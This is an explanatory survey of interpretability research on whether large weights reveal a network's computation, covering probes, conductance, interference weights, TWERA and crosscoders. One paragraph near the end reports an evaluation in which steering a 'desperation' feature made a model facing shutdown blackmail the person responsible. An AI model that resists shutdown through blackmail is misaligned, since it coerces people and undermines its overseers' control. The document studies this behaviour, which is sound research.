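The logistic regression in the original project had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing the asthma weight to zero or a positive number. The neural networks were more accurate. On one data set, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients because, although they knew ways to fix the asthma problem, they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network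 might recommend sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 patients with 46 features each and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It again associated asthma with a lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also receive earlier or more intensive care. Patients without a recorded blood urea test had a lower predicted risk too, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy, so skipping the test would not protect anyone.

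Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes what the model learns about correlated ones. A model retrained without asthma might therefore shift some of asthma's negative weight to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma weight directly avoids this, but the data give little evidence of how large a positive weight should be, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment. Doctors would have to choose that number from their own knowledge.

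In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under existing care, and the negative weight is correct for that purpose.

### Direct and total effects inside a network

A network's causal diagram is fully known, since its arrows are the connections between units. The weight $w_{ij}$ gives the direct effect of unit $i$ on the summed input of unit $j$. The total effect of unit $i$ on the output also depends on later layers, which can cancel or amplify the direct effect.

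Even a chain of two units shows why the weight is not enough. The table adapts two examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues. The first unit has activation $y$ and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second produces the output.

| Output | Activation $y$ | Effect of raising $y$ by 0.01 | Effect of setting $y$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(y-1,\,0)$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(y-1,\,0)$ | 1.1 | +0.01 | −0.1 |
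| $\min(y,\,1)$ | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The direct effect is the same in all three rows, but the total effects differ. The last row also shows that the total effect depends on the size of the intervention. A small change in $y$ has no effect because the output has already reached its limit, while removing the unit reduces the output to zero.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a measure called conductance, which takes account of these limits. They start from a neutral input, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual one. At each point they multiply the slope of the output with respect to the unit by the slope of the unit with respect to the input, and then add up the results along the line:

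$$\text{Cond}(y) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output, $x_i'$ and $x_i$ are the neutral and actual values of input $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end. If $y$ starts at zero in the table, its conductance is 0, 0.1 and 1 in the three rows, the same as the drop in the output from removing the unit.

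One experiment compared conductance with internal influence on an image network with 5,484 filters. Both measures use the same line, but internal influence ignores how much the unit changes along it. Over 100 pictures, the correlation with the effect of removing a filter was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 removals on average, and only three pictures needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only five pictures. A filter that barely changes has little effect on the output, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

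These experiments concern single pictures. A unit's total effect can change from one picture to the next, even though its weights stay fixed. To summarise the effect in one number, a researcher has to choose a set of cases and a kind of intervention.

### Ranking units by the weights of a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test what information the activations contain. For example, a probe might use a word's activations to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. The probe has its own weight for each combination of unit and class, and researchers can also use these weights to rank units.

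Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied this idea to translation models and language models. They trained a logistic regression to predict properties such as part of speech, with L1 and L2 penalties on its weights. For each class, they sorted the units by absolute weight and took units from the top until they held a small percentage of the class's total weight. They then raised the percentage step by step and added the new units to the end of the list. A unit with a large weight for only one class can therefore rank high, which the plain sum would not guarantee.

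They tested the ranking in two ways. First they kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked units, set the rest to zero, and reused the original probe. Then they trained new probes on the selected units. The table gives the probes' accuracy at predicting English parts of speech from a translation model's units. A probe using all the units reached 93.5%.

| Units kept | Same probe, top units | Same probe, bottom units | New probe, top units | New probe, bottom units |
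|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The large gaps in the first two columns are unsurprising, because a probe can't predict much from the units it gave the smallest weights. The new probes are a better test of where the information is. They are only 4 to 9 points less accurate with the lowest-ranked units than with the highest-ranked ones, so much of the information is spread across units that the ranking puts last. However, giving each word its most frequent tag already reaches 91.6% accuracy, so even the full probe may mostly be learning to identify words.

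Dalvi and colleagues also removed units from the translation model itself. They compared the probe's ranking with one based on how closely each unit's activations match those of some unit in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50 units (2.5%) in the second ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the standard BLEU scale, whereas removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. Removing units in the probe's order did less damage than removing them from the top of the other ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. This is reasonable for a probe trained on parts of speech, since translation also depends on many other things, but it means that a large probe weight is limited evidence that the model relies on a unit.

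The probe's weights are not part of the model at all. Suppose that $y$ is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and that two units carry this information:

| Unit | Activation | Best probe weight | Weight to the model's next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $y$ plus noise | 0 | 1 |

The probe uses only the first unit, and the model uses only the second. Both sets of weights are correct but describe different calculations. A probe can also give a large weight to a suppressor variable, which only helps cancel noise.

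### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) raise two objections to ranking units this way. Researchers often judge a ranking by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it, which confuses the probe's quality with the ranking's. Researchers also tend to measure which information the units encode without checking whether the model uses it.

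The tests covered grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages, mostly in multilingual BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They compared three rankings of the units. The first used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second used a probe that assumes normally distributed activations and adds the most useful unit at each step. The third used no probe and ranked units by how much their average activation differs between classes, such as past and present tense.

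Antverg and Belinkov combined each probe with every ranking, including random and reversed ones, to separate the effects of the probes from those of the rankings. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe with its own best ranking. With only a few units, the linear probe also did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

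Part of the second probe's success came from memorising words. A test for this gives each word a random label and checks whether the probe can learn it. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real property, its accuracy is weak evidence about the property. The gap between the two accuracies was smaller for the second probe than for the linear one once the number of units was large enough.

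To address the objection about use, Antverg and Belinkov first set the model's units to zero in the order of each ranking. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the error rate. After 600 to 700 units were removed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings gave similar results, and in some settings removing the lowest-ranked units first worked better than removing the highest-ranked ones first.

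They then shifted the units instead. To change a word from class $z$ to class $z'$, they replaced the activation $h_k$ of each selected unit with

$$h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big),$$

where $q_k(z)$ is the unit's average activation in class $z$. The factor $\alpha_k$ is 8 for the highest-ranked unit and falls to 0 for the lowest. A successful shift changes only the intended property, so that "makes" becomes "made" and not "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units of the ranking without a probe produced such a change in 37% of predictions. Setting the same 50 units to zero produced none.

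For three properties in three layers, the paper gives the share of successful changes at the point where shifting more units stopped helping. Averaged over these nine settings, the results are:

| Ranking | Successful changes | Units shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the linear probe | 32% | 79 |
| Probe assuming normal distributions | 25% | 96 |
| Difference in average activation | 36% | 44 |

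The probe that was usually more accurate gave the worst ranking for changing what the model does. This is good evidence that encoding information is different from using it, although Antverg and Belinkov also found that the two overlap. The ranking by difference in average activation did best, but only by a moderate margin. It produced more successful changes than the linear probe's ranking in five of the nine settings, usually with fewer units.

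The test also favours this ranking, because the intervention moves each unit in proportion to the difference in its average activation and so moves the top-ranked units furthest. The best results needed shifts of up to eight times that difference, which may have pushed some activations far outside their normal range. The experiment shows that the units can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses them.

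Later work mostly supports the distinction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. One way to check whether the model uses the information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and others used a probe to find the direction in which the activations encode a property, then removed that whole direction. This is probably a better test than removing single units when many units hold the same information.

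*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes to reverse the probe by reconstructing the activations from a list of candidate features. An ordinary probe can show that a speech model's activations reveal who is speaking, for example, but not whether the speaker's identity shapes them more than the sounds of the words do. The reversed probe is meant to compare these contributions. But it still describes what the activations contain, so a feature could shape them strongly without affecting the model's output.

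Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions with ones from another picture changed the answer, although a probe found little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but the same replacement no longer changed the answer. Replacing activations identifies which positions affect the answer, but not whether they carry the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

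## Do large weights between a language model's features show how it computes?

A single unit of a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a ranking of units is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network that describes the model in terms of learned features, such as "text in Chinese", and then calculate the weights between these features. Some of these weights describe computations the model uses. Others exist only because the model stores many features in few dimensions, and they can be just as large.

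### Features, transcoders and virtual weights

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token of the text. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result to it, so a layer can directly use the output of a much earlier one.

A transcoder imitates one feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output by way of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Every feature has an encoder vector, which holds the weights with which it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector, which holds the weights with which it writes to the stream. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer as

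$$h_i\,V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$. The activation changes with the text, but $V_{ij}$ is fixed. It is a virtual weight: the model doesn't store it anywhere, and one finds it by multiplying out the vectors on the way from one feature to the other. It covers only the direct effect, since features also influence each other through attention and through features in between.

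Virtual weights are misleading when the stream has fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose that a two-dimensional stream carries three features, and that a later layer should read each feature back unchanged. One good arrangement points the features in three directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own copy in the later layer and −0.5 to each of the other two copies. The task requires only the three weights of 1, and the six weights of −0.5 arise because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

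If only one feature is active and the later units use ReLU, the negative sums become zero and these extra weights do no harm, but if two features are active at a strength of 1, each comes out as 0.5. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these interference weights, meaning virtual weights between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

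Training shrinks useless weights, which earlier sections gave as a reason to trust large ones. That argument is much weaker for virtual weights. When training changes a feature's encoder or decoder vector, it changes the virtual weights to many other features at once. A harmful virtual weight may therefore remain because removing it would damage useful ones.

### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

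Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the problem in a network small enough to check every weight. It has 100 input features, each active in 2% of cases, and has to reproduce them after squeezing them through 20 dimensions:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The virtual weights form the 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^\top W$. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but this is impossible for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

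Suppose each of the 100 features has a weight of 1 to itself. The table's eigenvalues then add up to 100, and at most 20 of them are nonzero, so the squares of all its entries add up to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The squares of the 100 useful weights add up to 100. The other 9,900 weights are interference, and their squares must add up to at least 400, so these weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

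On average, a feature's summed absolute weight score contains 1 from its useful weight and at least 4 from interference, or almost 20 if the interference is spread evenly. The score would then mostly measure how the feature's direction happens to lie relative to those of other features.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to tell useful weights from interference. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights of a network that had room for every feature. The other removes a single virtual weight and counts it as useful if the model's error, or loss, increases. Training a second network from a different random start can also help, because the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

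In this first network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. But in an earlier language model, the real and interference weights of a feature for encoded computer data overlapped in size, so Olah and colleagues built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions. This network had to combine features as well as reproduce them, and its real and interference weights also overlapped in size.

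Measuring the loss for every pair of features is too expensive in a large model, so Olah and colleagues compared four cheaper filters with it:

- the size of the virtual weight
- its average contribution to the later feature
- an average that counts cases more when the later feature is strongly active
- how often the connection has any effect

They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The comparison looked much more promising when they added up the loss effects of the weights each filter found instead of counting the weights. Missing one important weight does more harm than missing a hundred trivial ones, and the sum reflects that.

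The toy model also shows why it matters which features are active together. One version had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred in the same input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is expected because a weight between features that never occur together does not increase the network's loss.

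Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note's results like preliminary findings presented for a few minutes at a lab meeting. They are also unsure whether interference can be ignored when judging a model's safety. Interference weights are real parts of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

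### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model they trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. A transcoder with 4,096 features stands in for its feed-forward layer.

The model has no normalisation layers, so every path between two parts is a fixed product of matrices. Its 5,120 possible inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. Its outputs are logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying out all the paths gives six families of virtual weights.

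| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logits | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs, through attention | Logits | 83.9 million |
| Inputs, through attention | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs | Attention pattern | 104.9 million |

The original model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version computes exactly the same outputs. But fewer than 5 million numbers, including the transcoder's, determine all 331 million weights, so the weights can't all vary independently.

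The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper. The model has read everything up to "IN" and correctly predicts "E". Its prediction is based on the sum of the scores from three paths, none of which ranks "E" first. "Mrs" scores highest on the direct path from the current input, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the feed-forward path. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

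The largest weight leading directly from the token "IN" to the logits is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A continuation that the model had no reason to learn would therefore come first in a ranking by size.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to separate such weights from useful ones. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the model with the weight and the model without it. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of one token, the formula is

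$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\operatorname{avg}\!\big(h^2\,p(1-p)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the activation of the source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the target token, and the average is over all tokens in the text. If the source is a token, $h$ is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere.

The product $w^2h^2$ is the squared contribution, which Wanda also uses. The new factor, $p(1-p)$, measures how easily a change in the logit moves the probability. It is close to zero when other paths have already made the target token very unlikely. Suppose that a source token makes up one in every 1,000 tokens and has two weights:

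| Weight | Probability of the target token | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0000032 |

The second weight is a tenth of the size of the first but 1,600 times as effective.

Effectiveness can't show whether the effect is good or bad. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when someone removes the weight, so it is positive for a weight that improves predictions. Removing a weight to one logit changes the loss on a single token by

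$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-hw})\big) + \begin{cases} hw & \text{if the target token comes next,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $h = 1$, $w = 2$ and $p = 0.2$, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.81 when the target token comes next and lowers it by 0.19 when another token does. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the target comes next in more than about 9.5% of such cases.

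"utions" never follows "IN", so only the first term remains. That term is negative for any positive weight, so the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful however large it is. It does little damage, because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capital letters that could plausibly continue a word.

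Effectiveness also varies far more than weight size. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the largest. The summed score is almost useless here because removing the few most effective connections would barely change it. At least half of the 4,096 weights are about a third of the largest or more, so the sum is at least about 680 times the largest weight, and no single connection can contribute more than about 0.15% of it.

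### When the largest weights are the right ones

The large weights are sometimes quite helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead barely changes the top of the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but the feature's most harmful weights are still near the top, mixed with helpful ones.

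The sizes of the weights don't show which of these two cases applies. Helpful and harmful weights occur at all sizes across the model. Someone who knows what a feature responds to may notice that Arabic tokens look wrong for a French feature, but this works only if the feature already makes sense.

A third feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these inputs nearly cancel. A position that adds to the feature through the direct path subtracts almost the same amount through attention, and the sum of the two effects never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The large weights therefore wrongly suggest that the feature detects where in a document a token stands.

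The feature recognises line breaks indirectly. Attention supplies the same kind of signal for line breaks and for other blank characters in code, and large negative weights from the other blanks stop the feature from responding to them. Effectiveness and helpfulness both rank these negative weights near the top, along with the small positive weight from the line break. This is the problem of cancelling paths from the small networks in earlier sections, and one can't detect it from the size of any single weight.

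### How many virtual weights does the model need?

To see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness across the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, with extra samples at both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

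They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used to compute the scores. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.4 |
| 45% | 0.0001 | 29.4 |
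| 70% | 0.011 | 29.7 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 31.5 |

(The study's introduction gives the damage from removing 85% as 0.1 nats.) At every share, removing weights by effectiveness did far less damage than removing them by size. Among the separate families, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits. These results are strong evidence that most virtual weights in this model are dispensable and that size is a poor guide to which ones.

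But removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, roughly 17 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Removing 99% brings the number close to 2.9 million, but the model then performs much worse.

The results for helpfulness are similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful, and the rest had no effect. Many of these values are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. In total, though, the helpful weights improved the loss 13 times as much as the harmful ones worsened it. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights would provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would provide 99%. These figures add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

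Even an interference weight is a real part of how the model calculates, so the paper doesn't conclude that virtual weights are misleading in themselves. It attributes the remaining density mainly to the choice of features. With better features, the same model might need far fewer connections between them. Several of the transcoder's features respond to more than one thing, and the attention heads probably do too. This doesn't affect the example of "IN" and "utions", because that weight connects two plain tokens.

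It is less certain how far the numbers apply to other models. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and in the toy model, interference looked different once the network was fully trained. Both measures also take a lot of computation. The effectiveness scores required about 537 million tokens of text, and Turner and colleagues say that neither measure scales well to the largest language models.

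### Weighting by coactivation

Researchers had already used corrections that take less compute in circuit tracing, a method that maps which features led a model to its answer on one prompt. Such a map includes only features active on that prompt, so it leaves out most interference. Describing the model across all prompts requires virtual weights, which include the interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

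The first correction, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average contribution that feature $i$ makes to feature $j$, counting only tokens on which $j$ is active:

$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\operatorname{avg}\!\big(h_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_j > 0]\big).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[h_j > 0]$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. Features often respond to unrelated things when they are only weakly active, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which $j$ is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

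$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\operatorname{avg}(h_ih_j)}{\operatorname{avg}(h_j)}.$$

For example, suppose feature $i$ has an activation of 2 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. Three later features receive input from it. The second of these has an activation of 1 on 2% of tokens, including every token on which $i$ is active.

| Later feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
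| Never active together with $i$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active when $i$ is | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Switched off by $i$ | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures correctly discard the first connection, whose large weight never matters. They also discard the third, although it may be the most important of the three. Feature $i$ prevents the third feature from becoming active, so the two are never active together and the averages can't distinguish suppression from irrelevance. Effectiveness avoids this error for weights that lead to features, because Turner and colleagues recalculate whether the feature would have become active without the weight. Apart from such cases, a closely matched version of ERA gave values similar to effectiveness in their model.

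Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, arrive at a related formula for sparse autoencoders. They measure the interaction of two features as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the two decoder vectors, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often the features are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. Two features with a large overlap don't interact at all if they never occur together. Like the mean contribution of a single unit, the product can't tell a frequent weak interaction from a rare strong one, although the three factors show the difference separately. ERA has the same limitation.

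### Predicting which feature changes an answer

If TWERA finds the connections that matter, it should help predict what a feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report a test of this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). They start by asking the model what colour grass is. Two features active on the prompt look like features for "green", because they respond to similar texts and their direct weights to the output favour similar words. But suppressing the first feature leaves the answer unchanged, while suppressing the second changes it from "Green" to "Red".

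The features that the two feed into, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The first feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The second feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests a further experiment, which worked. When the question asked for the hexadecimal code of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

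The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one, most likely first. The table gives the average rank of the feature that changed the answer, scaled so that 0 means always first, 1 means always last and guessing gives 0.5.

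| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus output words it favours | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The output words barely helped. They come from virtual weights that lead straight to the logits, with no correction for coactivation. The later features helped more, but even the best result was closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The test also used only ten groups, and the authors call the work preliminary. It didn't include later features ranked by plain virtual weight, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the correction and how much came from looking at later features at all.

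The method also picked out a feature that can make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, one led to features about acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail. None of the other candidates had this effect.

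### Does the result depend on the text?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA depends on the text used to calculate it. Virtual weights depend only on the model, but TWERA's formula also includes coactivation averages, which are taken over a collection of text. If the collection contained no web pages, the first "green" feature might never be active together with features for colour codes, and TWERA would give those connections a value of zero. TWERA values also often differ greatly from the virtual weights, so the coactivation averages determine much of the ranking.

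The objection is correct, but it applies to any measure of what a model uses in practice, including effectiveness and helpfulness, as it did to Wanda's calibration text. Researchers can address it by choosing text that resembles the model's intended use and checking whether the ranking changes with different text.

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, doesn't need a collection of text. It starts from the weights alone and keeps only those that stand out, for example connections between features that lie more than three standard deviations from the average. It uses these connections to list words that might activate a feature, then runs each word through the model and keeps the ones that do.

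For features that respond to particular words, the descriptions were at least as good as those of existing methods. But many features depend on context, and for these the large weights can mislead. The final check is essential because it uses a small experiment on the model instead of trusting a large weight. It can only test words that activate a feature, not words that the feature promotes in the output.

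### Decoder norms and features specific to one model

Researchers also use the size of a feature's outgoing weights to see what further training changed in a model. Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each of its features has one activation but two decoder vectors, one to reconstruct each model's activations.

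The norm of a decoder vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it is a close relative of the summed score. The usual comparison between the two models is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

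A feature with equal norms in the base and chat models gets 0.5, and one whose norm is zero in the base model gets 1. Researchers take values above 0.9 as a sign that the feature exists only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this reading can be wrong. The original crosscoder's L1 penalty, which for each feature is the activation times the sum of the two norms, can cause two kinds of error.

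They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature's activation is 1, and its true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If training minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times each norm, the best norms are 0.6 and 0. The feature then gets a value of 1 and looks specific to the chat model, although the base model also has it.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for one shared feature with two norms of 1 as for two separate features with one norm of 1 each, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

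To detect both errors, they take the chat model's version of a feature and calculate the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits each model's activations. For the base model this is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \big\lVert \beta\,f_j^{(n)}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}^{(n)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $f_j^{(n)}$ is the feature's activation on token $n$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}^{(n)}$ holds the base model's activations. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. In the example of complete shrinkage it would be 0.3. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructed part reveals decoupling.

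Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Judged by decoder norms, 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's features were specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text instead of penalizing the norms. Splitting a concept in two uses more of that allowance, so training discourages it. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as specific to the chat model passed the check.

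They also tested whether these features matter to the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the output remained from the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ and split them in half. The upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the lower half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did about as well as the lower half or worse.

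The L1 crosscoder had still learned useful features, but decoder norm was a poor measure of their importance. With all features included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over full responses. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by their new check instead of by decoder norm, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's top half.

Even when such a label is correct, a crosscoder can't show whether chat training created the feature or only changed when an existing one becomes active. The crosscoders' features also missed important differences between the base and chat models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the features did. The experiments cover only the middle layers of small models.
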